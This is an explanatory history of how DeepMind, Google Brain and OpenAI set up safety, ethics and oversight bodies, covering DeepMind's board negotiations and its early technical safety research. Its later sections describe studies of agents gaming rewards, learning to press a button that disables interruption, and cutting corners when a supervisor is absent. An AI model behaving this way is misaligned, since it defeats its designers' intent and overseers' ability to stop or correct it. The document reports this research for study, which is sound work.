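# How AI labs set up their first safety teams, 2014–2022

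## The labs and their worries before safety teams existed

An AI safety team is a group of employees who study how their company's AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it. At the start of 2014 the leading AI labs had no such staff. By November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, several large AI companies had set up at least one team of this kind, under names such as "safety", "alignment", "policy" and "ethics". Much of the early history took place at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI, which were all capabilities labs, meaning organisations whose main work is making AI systems more powerful. DeepMind and OpenAI were also aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

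### DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $600 million. According to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, held about 27% of the shares at the time of the sale. Hassabis held about 21%, and the three founders together held about 31%. A DeepMind spokesperson told the outlet that the founders had always had a majority on the board.

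Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, two of DeepMind's smaller investors, matter to the history of AI safety because they feared the advanced AI that the lab was trying to build. Musk owned about 3%. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. In a reply to the online post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund had joined only the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1%. The two men's shares alone were too small to let them steer the lab. After Google bought DeepMind, it covered the lab's costs, which grew quickly. DeepMind went from fewer than 100 people to more than 500, and in 2015 it spent £44.3 million on staff and lost £54.3 million.

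Google Brain began inside Google in 2011, so it never had outside investors. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Google Brain*, the engineer Jeff Dean ran into Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, in a Google kitchen, heard about an experiment with neural networks, and joined it in his "20 percent time", the share of the week that Google let engineers spend on side projects. Fortune's *Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is quietly betting on the next wave* (2025) reports that Dean was leading the group by 2012. Brain's research went into translation, search results and advertising, so its mistakes could reach the public, unlike those of a game-playing program. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023.

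OpenAI, a non-profit, came last. In its founding statement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) named Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and listed donors who had together committed $1 billion, including Thiel, Amazon Web Services and Infosys. The founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of that in the next few years. They wrote that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly, but they announced no safety unit. In the copy of the statement that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders want AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

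### Rewards and predicted words

All three labs worked in machine learning, where a program learns a skill from data or experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of the early safety research concerned a branch called reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. DeepMind's DQN is a simple example. Google DeepMind describes it as a program that learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. DQN tried moves, recorded whether points followed, and over many games learned to choose the moves that tended to bring points.

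A reward function scores what happens, and an AI system tries to raise that score. Atari games already keep score, but for most tasks outside games a person has to write the reward function and may get it wrong. Dario Amodei, a researcher who had just moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, gave an example in an interview with the Future of Life Institute (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). A designer wants a robot to clean a room and rewards it for seeing less dirt. The robot can earn the highest reward by cleaning the whole room, but it can earn the same reward with less work by shutting its eyes. Researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means gaining high reward in a way the designers did not want. It is one form of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

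Developers train a language model to predict text. Given "The cat sat on the", a good model assigns a high probability to "mat" and a very low one to "parliament". It produces sentences by repeatedly choosing a word, adding it to the text and predicting the next. Nobody has to write a reward function for cleaning or winning, but the model also learns whatever is in its training text, including insults. Language models were a minor topic in the safety research of 2016. They became central after 2017, when Google Brain researchers invented the Transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models since.

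### Accidents, misuse and unfair treatment

People worried about AI for different reasons in these years. Some feared that a system would cause unintended harm. Others feared that someone would use a working system as a weapon, or that systems already on the market treated some groups worse than others. Each concern had its own experts and meetings, and the labs eventually set up a different kind of team for each.

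*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design of a machine learning system. A mild case is a cleaning robot that shuts its eyes because it is rewarded for seeing no messes. A severe case is a system much more capable than its makers pursuing a badly specified objective.

Most of the people who thought hardest about the severe case worked outside machine learning. Amodei named two of them in the interview: Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Researchers, donors and writers who believed that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe gathered around them. Many had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do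 the most good with limited money and time. This group can be called the AI risk community.

Machine learning researchers had studied smaller accidents for years, such as a robot helicopter crashing while it learns to fly, but Amodei found their work scattered across largely unrelated papers. Many of his colleagues had no patience with fears of larger disasters. Ng compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and at four White House symposia in 2016, Conn watched speaker after speaker insist on discussing only short-term problems. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 had brought together some people from both sides, but the disagreement continued.

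Amodei treated the two fears as one problem at different scales. If a system far more capable than a human hacked its reward, he argued, the result would look like the scenarios in Bostrom's writing, and researchers could already test for reward hacking in the systems they had. This turned safety into a job that a lab could hire an engineer to do. The argument assumes that lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, which Amodei offered in 2016 as a hope because he did not yet have evidence for it. The staff who later worked on accidents formed *technical safety teams*, groups of researchers employed to study how a lab's kind of AI could behave harmfully and how to prevent it.

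**Misuse.** A system that does exactly what its user wants is still dangerous if the user is a criminal or an oppressive government. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) was the founding survey of this worry. Its definition of malicious use includes any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and it sorts the threats into digital ones (automated hacking), physical ones (attacks with swarms of small drones) and political ones (targeted propaganda, faked video, mass surveillance).

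The survey grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, where specialists in AI safety met others from cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The AI risk community was strongly represented among its 26 authors, with seven from the Future of Humanity Institute and four from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Three, including Amodei, worked at OpenAI. Others came from a security company, a defence think tank and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. Miles Brundage, the lead author, was already working on such questions in Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute's research topics included the use of AI by "bad actors".

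Better reward functions don't prevent misuse. Brundage and his co-authors recommended that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it and consider giving outsiders controlled access instead of releasing the full system. They also wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers. This advice was awkward for OpenAI, whose founders had promised two years earlier to strongly encourage their researchers to publish. Policy teams came to handle decisions about what to release and what to tell governments.

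**Unfair treatment.** This harm had already happened. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) singles out COMPAS, a program that estimates for US judges how likely a person is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS more often marked Black people than white people as likely to reoffend when they did not go on to do so.

The research behind this worry is older than the labs. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) traces it to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers began to measure discrimination in hiring and standardised tests. It long remained a small subject in machine learning. Cathy O'Neil, in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), recalled that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else thinking about them.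 She was writing about a one-day workshop held in Montreal in December 2014 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers, Hardt and Barocas, described its subject in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* as the role of machine learning in decisions about employment, healthcare, education and policing. In 2018, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, by Chouldechova and Roth, described a major subfield with its own conference.

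This community drew on law and the social sciences as well as computing, and some of its members asked whether anyone should build a given system at all, which accident researchers rarely did. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) gives police use of facial recognition as an example. Companies that hired from this field set up *AI ethics teams*, whose researchers study unfairness, exclusion and other social harms of AI systems in use.

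Safety and fairness research were never clearly separate. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. Amodei described this as an accident in which software trained mostly on pictures of white people guessed at an unfamiliar image instead of flagging it as uncertain. A fairness researcher would start by asking whose faces were missing from the data and why nobody at the company had noticed. Both accounts are correct, but they lead to different fixes. Amodei also said in 2016 that he had met nobody who thought either subject unworthy of study; people simply chose differently. The later division into separate teams therefore had at least as much to do with where the staff had trained as with any difference between the harms.

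### From a personal interest to a dedicated team

Before AI labs had safety teams, individual researchers discussed AI's possible harms. In 2011, a year after DeepMind began, the website Less Wrong asked Legg how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction. In a reply reprinted in NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he said that extinction would probably come eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that it mattered a great deal whether this happened within a year of human-level AI or within a million years. Hanna Wallach, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, spoke at the Montreal workshop in 2014. Microsoft's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015) presents the talk as her own and doesn't mention a unit behind it.

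*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came about in this way. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, and they thanked the group for "a supportive environment" and for encouraging them to publish, but named no safety unit. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported a fourth author, Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley. By the end of August 2016, about two months after the paper appeared, Amodei had left for OpenAI and was planning the follow-up work there. Google could still collaborate on it, but the work grew out of personal interest and so moved with him.

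A dedicated team is harder to lose because it has named staff, a remit, a budget, and a manager who answers for the results. DeepMind Ethics & Society, launched in October 2017, is a clear example. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) reported that the unit had two heads, Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, and a staff of eight that DeepMind planned to triple within a year, and that it would study the ethical challenges that come with the spread of AI. DeepMind's agent alignment team is another example. According to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), by December 2019 Jan Leike led the team, which was one of three in a larger technical group on AGI.

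In November 2016 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired three researchers, including Leike, into an "AI safety group", but that it was unclear when DeepMind had formed the group. Budgets are even harder to establish than founding dates because labs rarely published them, so headcount usually has to serve as a substitute. A team can also have staff, money and a manager but no say over what its company releases.

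The table lists the main units in order of their first year. Some were not strictly teams. DeepMind's ethics board was an oversight body, Microsoft's Aether was a committee, and Google's AI Principles reviews were a procedure. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported the DeepMind board on the day of the sale. A question mark marks an uncertain year, usually because the unit may have started earlier.

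| First year | Unit | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Ethics board | DeepMind (Google) |
| 2016? | AI safety group, later several technical safety teams | DeepMind (Google) |
| 2016 | First safety researchers | OpenAI |
| 2017 | DeepMind Ethics & Society | DeepMind (Google) |
| 2017 | Ethical AI research team | Google |
| 2017? | Aether committee | Microsoft |
| 2018? | Policy team | OpenAI |
| 2018 | AI Principles reviews | Google |
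| 2018? | Responsible AI team | Facebook |
| 2021? | Alignment team | OpenAI |
| 2021? | Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team | Twitter |

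## DeepMind's attempts to win an independent oversight board

DeepMind's ethics board, the first entry in the table, predates all of the lab's safety teams. The founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, wanted a board that Google did not control to have authority over how Google used their technology. They tried for about seven years to get one, but when the talks ended in 2021, they had a review board made up mostly of Google executives.

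### The condition of sale

Word of the board leaked on the day of the sale in January 2014. Two people familiar with the deal told Efrati that Google had agreed to the board to prevent abuse of the technology. According to *Googles deepmind acquisition might be about search not robots*, DeepMind had made the deal conditional on a joint board that would write rules for how Google could use DeepMind's work. The same article repeats a report that the new staff would answer to Jeff Dean, and it suggests that Google wanted them for its search engine. The board's rules could have applied to ordinary products long before anyone built AGI.

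It is hard to know how much the board mattered when the founders chose a buyer. Three years later, in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, Jaan Tallinn said that Google's bid was not the best in purely financial terms, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board. He added that he did not know the details of the negotiations.

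*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind, gives the fullest account. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, as well as on Suleyman, by then estranged from Hassabis, and rivals such as OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay about the book, gives some of its findings. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The reviewer thinks Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for a board. The board was therefore a real condition of the sale, but probably not the deciding one for Hassabis.

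DeepMind may also have had a stronger promise in writing. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* summarises a 2019 profile of the lab in The Economist's magazine *1843*. According to the profile, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Outsiders did not know who sat on the board, but all three founders were rumoured to be members.

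This story comes largely from one unnamed person familiar with the transaction, who thought the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Even if that is right, control over AGI has no effect until people agree that a system counts as AGI, which they could dispute for years. The founders soon began asking Google for something stronger, which is better evidence of what the contract was worth to them.

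### One meeting at SpaceX

The board met only once, in August 2015, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. DeepMind had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and presented its plans to them. Four months later OpenAI announced its existence, with Musk as co-chair and Hoffman among the donors. Hassabis was furious. In a passage that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that the two men "used what they had heard to double-cross him".

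Musk was a poor choice of overseer. He had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, and according to Mallaby he was still bitter a year later that the founders had preferred Google. He had also quarrelled with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. DeepMind needed outsiders who understood advanced AI and took its dangers seriously. In 2015 few people with money and influence did, and some of those who did were inclined to start their own lab.

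Much of Mallaby's account comes from Hassabis, so Musk's side deserves some weight too. Musk often said he feared AI controlled by a big corporation. An internal board that kept its discussions confidential would have done little to calm that fear.

Hassabis gave the public a different account in January 2016, five months after the meeting and one month after OpenAI's launch. When a Guardian reporter asked whether DeepMind would publish anything about the board, he answered, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." He said its purpose for the moment was to educate its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened yet. A year later DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board or whether it had met. A spokesperson said only that the company needed independent experts from outside AI and that it took time to bring them up to speed. By then Lucid.AI,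 a much smaller company in Texas, had named some or all of the six members of its ethics board, including a Unicef official and a professor at Imperial College.

Nick Bostrom defended the silence, telling the newspaper that because the board was supposed to deal with long-term issues, doing the work well was probably more important than doing it quickly. This assumed that work was going on, but if Mallaby is right, the board had not met for 17 months when Bostrom spoke. That is hard to reconcile with "progressing very well", unless Hassabis already had a replacement in mind.

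### Project Mario

The founders wanted a replacement, and this time they asked for a share of formal control. Mallaby reports that in negotiations called Project Mario, they proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet and three independents. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, either would have needed the votes of at least two independents for a simple majority. In 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, an outline of the main points of a deal.

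The founders argued that one company should not control a technology this powerful. For this reason, they considered a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) describes another option, a partial spin-out that would have made DeepMind a partly separate company. Tallinn had made a similar case in 2017, saying that giving control of powerful AI to the highest bidder was unlikely to lead to a good world. He especially feared an arms race in autonomous weapons.

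Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected. *Book review* describes considerable tension between him and Hassabis around 2017 and calls Pichai "a bit myopic" about what AI could become. The reviewer thinks Google's founders understood the future of AI better but were no longer involved enough in running the company to outweigh him.

Pichai had good reasons to refuse, whatever he thought about AGI. Google had bought all of DeepMind and funded all its work. The lab's annual losses reached £477 million in 2019, nearly nine times the 2015 figure. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, the parent company covered these losses and badly wanted to make money from the research. Under the Project Mario plan, Alphabet would have kept funding the lab but held three of nine votes.

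By 2019 Google was also using DeepMind's technology to help manage energy use in its data centres and to adjust the screen brightness of Android phones. A board that could restrict the technology might have interfered with products that people already used. Google had another reason for caution after the SpaceX meeting, where two outsiders had seen DeepMind's plans before going on to back a competitor. It was not obvious that nine people agreed on by the two companies would keep the public safer than a listed company that answered to shareholders, regulators and courts. Google could also point to its own rules after it published its AI Principles in 2018.

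Much of the disagreement was about how soon AGI might arrive, and in 2017 neither side could prove its case. If AGI was close, the founders were asking for a sensible precaution that required a moderate sacrifice from Google, but if it was decades away, they were asking Google to give up control of an expensive subsidiary because of a danger that nobody could yet demonstrate.

Hoffman pledged $1 billion to DeepMind's effort. At the 2019 rate, that would have covered the lab's losses for less than two years, and it would still have needed computers on the scale that Google provided. The founders had a much stronger bargaining position in 2014, when Facebook and Musk also wanted to buy the company, than after the sale, when they could threaten to leave but Google owned what they had built.

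The two sides discussed another set of terms in 2018 but still did not reach a final agreement. In April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the effort to win a more autonomous structure was over, according to Slashdot's report on the Wall Street Journal article. He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Under the nine-seat plan, by contrast, Alphabet would have needed to persuade independent members.

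### What DeepMind had instead

During these private talks, DeepMind publicly set up several other bodies. The most independent was a panel to oversee its health projects, such as its partnerships with British hospitals. The panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Its members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Eileen Burbidge, the chair of the industry body Tech City UK. Suleyman promised that the members would be unpaid, sign no contract, and be free to speak about what they found.

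In 2018 Google moved DeepMind's commercial health work into its own health division, which raised fears about patients' data. The next year Google disbanded a London panel that had reviewed its health-care AI for about three years. Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements* quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting disagreements about the panel's effectiveness. The panel's members could criticise the company in public, but they could not keep the panel going once Google had reorganised the business it oversaw.

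DeepMind also helped found the Partnership on AI, an industry group, with Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. Suleyman was one of its two interim co-chairs. He said the group would complement DeepMind's internal ethics board rather than replace it, although by Mallaby's account that board was already inactive.

DeepMind Ethics & Society followed in October 2017. Its two heads wrote in the launch post that AI could benefit the world "only if held to the highest ethical standards", as IFLScience reported. According to *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017), the unit would publish research on topics such as bias in AI systems and the economic effects of automation. Outside fellows, including Bostrom and the economist Jeffrey Sachs, advised the unit.

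Unlike the 2014 board, Ethics & Society worked in public, but it lacked the power that the founders were then asking Google for. It could publish research on the dangers of a product but could not stop the company from selling it. The fellows were also advisers without a vote. DeepMind's technical safety research, which Legg supported from early on, was separate.

An internal group called the Institutional Review Committee came closer to making decisions than Ethics & Society did, because it dealt with actual releases. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* says that the committee oversaw DeepMind's human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It later became the Responsibility and Safety Council. But it was part of the company whose work it reviewed, so it could not address the founders' original worry about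 what DeepMind's owner might do.

### Hassabis's proposal of 2026

Hassabis stayed at Google after the talks failed. For years he had hoped that the best AI researchers would work together in a single group, and he sometimes imagined them in a secluded research centre modelled partly on the Manhattan Project. An independent board would have made sense for such a project, because it could have governed the technology by governing the one leading group. OpenAI's founding damaged this hope, and ChatGPT's success ended it. "This is wartime," he told Mallaby five months after ChatGPT's release. By then, an independent board at DeepMind could have slowed the company's work without slowing that of its competitors.

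Hassabis later proposed putting the authority outside the companies. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published in July 2026, called on the United States to create a standards body for the most capable AI models. He gave the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it showed signs of deceiving people. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

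Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that independent members should hold a majority of the board's seats. Under Project Mario, they would have held a third. The rules would eventually have the force of law and would also apply to DeepMind's competitors, which removes one of the strongest objections to the earlier plan, that Google would be giving up something its rivals kept. Most of the money would still come from the industry, and Hassabis wants the labs to help design the first tests.

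The new body would also have a different job from the old board. In 2014 the founders wanted rules for what Google could do with their technology, whereas the standards body would check whether a model is dangerous before its release. Hassabis does not propose to give it any say over which customers a company serves or what they use the model for. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on the proposal, discusses a dispute over customer use. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, resigned after he failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The commentator argues that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen.

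## DeepMind's technical safety team, 2016 to 2022

Some DeepMind researchers were studying whether anyone could control AGI while the company's founders negotiated with Google over who would control it. The researchers asked how to stop a learning system safely, how to give it the right goal and how to tell whether it had learned that goal. Most of their early results came from very small simulated worlds.

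### The hires of 2016

In November 2016, Business Insider reported that three researchers had joined DeepMind, Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had worked as an engineer at Google, and Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge. Krakovna and Leike already had close ties to the AI risk community. She had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and he was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

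Leike wrote on his website that he worked on problems "orthogonal to capability", such as how to design or learn a good objective. Making a system more capable does not solve such problems, because a more capable system may pursue the wrong objective more effectively. Legg had been publicly discussing the risk of extinction from AI since at least 2011, and he co-authored two of the group's main papers.

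It is unclear when the group began. Krakovna announced on Twitter that she had "just joined DeepMind's AI safety group", which suggests it existed before she arrived. DeepMind did not immediately answer Business Insider's request for comment. The best earlier evidence is a paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, which a leading conference accepted in May 2016. It shows that DeepMind was paying someone to do safety research at least six months before the press noticed. But Orseau and Armstrong thank "many people" at DeepMind without mentioning a safety group, so the work may be older than the team.

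### Why a robot might avoid its off switch

Operators sometimes need to stop a machine that is about to do damage. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong studied a side effect of stopping a system that is still learning. If being stopped reduces the system's reward, it may learn to avoid the situations in which people stop it, or even to disable the stop button.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. The reward for carrying is higher because the designers want the robot to do that. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person rushes out, shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort, although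 nobody intended this and the reward function was correct.

Whether a robot falls into this trap depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, keeps a table of estimates. Each entry Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s. After every step, the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

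Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the new situation. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The "max" term is the highest estimate among the actions a′ the agent could take next.

Sarsa, another standard method, differs only in the last term:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

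In Sarsa, a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next, whether or not it is the best one.

Suppose the robot's day ends after one job and γ is 0.9. Going outside earns nothing, but the best action once outside, carrying a box, is worth 1. Q-learning values going outside at 0.9, even if someone stops the robot on half of its trips, because it uses only the value of the best available action. Sarsa averages over the actions that actually follow. Half the time the robot carries a box and half the time it is forced to stop, which is worth 0, so Sarsa values going outside at 0.45. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so the robot goes outside if it uses Q-learning but stays in to sort if it uses Sarsa.

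Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa with a small change, so that the agent updates its table using an action drawn from its own normal behaviour instead of the one the operator forced on it. They called this version Safe-Sarsa and proved that it and ordinary Q-learning both end up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt them again.

The proofs require designers to build the interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's actions. If the shutdown looks to the agent like an event in the world, Q-learning will learn to avoid it, just as it would learn to avoid rain. The agent must also be able to reach every situation from every other one, so its environment cannot contain fatal mistakes. Early in training, the button must sometimes fail, which is a drawback in an emergency, because an agent that people always stop at the same place never learns what lies beyond it. The probability that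 a press works starts below 1 and rises towards it. The two researchers also did not know whether every learning method could be repaired so easily.

Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to answer an argument, made by Bostrom and others, that a superintelligent agent might resist being shut down because shutdown would reduce its expected reward. As a counterexample, they proved that designers could make even an idealised agent, one that would need more computation than any real computer can perform, safe to interrupt in a wide class of simulated worlds. Resistance to shutdown is therefore not inevitable, but the proof does not show how to prevent it in a real system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) welcomed the work in a notice, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), as "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility", meaning the problem of building an agent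 that does not resist correction.

### Eight tests on a grid

Orseau, Legg, the three new recruits and three other colleagues then built a set of tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes them as simple computer games on boards of at most ten by ten squares. The agent moves one square at a time. In many of the games, it earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point for every step.

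Each game has two scores. The agent sees the *reward* and learns from it, but it can't see the *performance* score, which measures what the designers want. In one game, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. If the agent pushes the box down into a corner, nobody can get it out, and the performance score falls by 10. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route earns a reward of 45 and a performance score of 35, while a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable earns 43 on both. An agent that learns only from the reward will therefore take the direct route and damage its surroundings to gain two points.

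Leike and his co-authors call a problem a *specification* problem if the two scores differ, and a *robustness* problem if the scores are the same but something else makes the task hard. They tested two recent learning programs, A2C and Rainbow. Rainbow uses Q-learning and is based on DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program.

| Problem | Kind | The game | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Specification | A tile stops the agent half the time; a button disables the tile | A2C learned to press the button; Rainbow did not |
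| Side effects | Specification | A box blocks the short route to the goal | Both ignored whether they could move the box back |
| Absent supervisor | Specification | A short cut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Both took the short cut when the supervisor was absent |
| Reward gaming | Specification | A boat earns points for crossing arrows on a track; in another game, a bucket over the agent's head makes dry tomatoes look watered | Both moved back and forth instead of racing, and used the bucket instead of watering |
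| Self-modification | Robustness | Whisky is worth 5 points but makes most later moves random | Rainbow drank it; the test did not suit A2C |
| Distributional shift | Robustness | The safe path past a lava lake moves by one square after training | Both did very badly |
| Adversaries | Robustness | A friend, an enemy or chance decides which of two boxes holds the reward | A2C did almost perfectly; Rainbow ended up doing poorly against the enemy |
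| Safe exploration | Robustness | The agent must cross an island without touching water, even while learning | Both learned the route but entered the water more than 100 times |

The off-switch result agreed with the 2016 theory, but only after Leike and colleagues changed Rainbow to learn from the move the interruption forced on it instead of the move it had chosen. The guarantee can therefore depend on small details of a program.

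The same learning rule, Q-learning, is less safe in the whisky game. It judges an action by the best outcome that could follow. This makes it indifferent to interruptions, but it also makes the whisky look harmless, because the best thing to do after drinking is still to walk straight to the gold. The drunken agent cannot do that, since it moves at random 90% of the time. When the researchers gave Rainbow the Sarsa rule instead, it learned to leave the whisky alone.

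The specification games judged agents by a score they never saw, because the researchers wanted to imitate real life, where designers often leave something out of the reward. This could be criticised as unfair, since no agent can satisfy a score it never sees. The researchers accepted that the failures were to be expected, because neither program had any means of dealing with these problems. They thought specification deserved more attention than robustness. Ordinary training already pushes towards robustness, because an agent that learns to cope with lava or enemies earns more reward, but nothing in training pushes an agent to correct a faulty reward function.

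The results are weak evidence of how often larger systems would misbehave, but the games turned several philosophical arguments into programs that anyone could download and run. The absent supervisor game is a small version of what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it no longer has to. Fortune reported on the tests in December 2017 under a headline about whether AI could "break free and kill us all". Researchers were still using five of the games in 2026, along with written versions of the same problems in settings such as moving a database.

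### Specification, robustness and assurance

The gridworlds left out some subjects that were hard to turn into a grid-based game, including interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained system) and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program has a certain property). Both matter because tests can reveal faults but can't prove that there are none.

In September 2018 the group started a public blog, and its first post classified these subjects. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2018), announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* that Ortega and Vishal Maini had divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means giving a system the purpose its designers intend. Robustness means that the system keeps working safely when conditions change or someone attacks it. Assurance means that people can check what it is doing and step in if necessary.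 According to an extract in *How DeepMind Plans to Build Safe AI* (2018), the lab's safety research covered both near-term and long-term risks.

Ortega and Maini did not claim that the scheme was complete. They expected their views to change and called the three areas a useful way to sort current and future research. The scheme spread outside the company, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same three headings.

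The scheme also helps with a disagreement about whether safety needs its own staff. Pushmeet Kohli, who led another research team at DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to effective altruism, that making AI reliable is a core part of building it, just as keeping a bridge standing is part of building a bridge, and that no firm leaves that job to a few "bridge not falling down engineers". This argument is convincing for robustness, because a program that breaks in unfamiliar conditions is a bad product and its makers will want to fix it. It is less convincing for specification, because a system with a slightly wrong goal can look like a very good product. That is a reason to employ people specifically to look for such faults.

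### Recursive reward modelling

The group's main proposal for specification, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), came two months after the blog. It deals with tasks that have no ready-made score, such as writing a novel or running a business. The designers train two programs instead of writing a reward function. A *reward model* learns from a person's feedback to predict how good that person would find an outcome, and an agent learns by trial and error to do well according to the reward model. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had already tried this together in 2017.

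The method stops working when people can't judge the outcome. An agent might write machine code that few people can read, or a novel that takes days to read. The proposed solution is to have AI systems help people judge, and to train those systems the same way.

To train an agent to write novels, the user first trains assistants on smaller tasks, such as summarising a plot, checking grammar or describing how a character develops. An educated person can judge these fairly easily, so ordinary reward modelling is enough. The user then trains the novel-writing agent, using the assistants' reports to give feedback instead of reading every draft in full. The reward model learns from this feedback, and the agent learns from the reward model. Once the agent is good enough, it can help the user judge the work of another agent with a harder task, and so on. In general, agent k − 1 helps a person evaluate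 agent k. Leike and colleagues compare the result to a company in which each manager only has to judge the people directly below.

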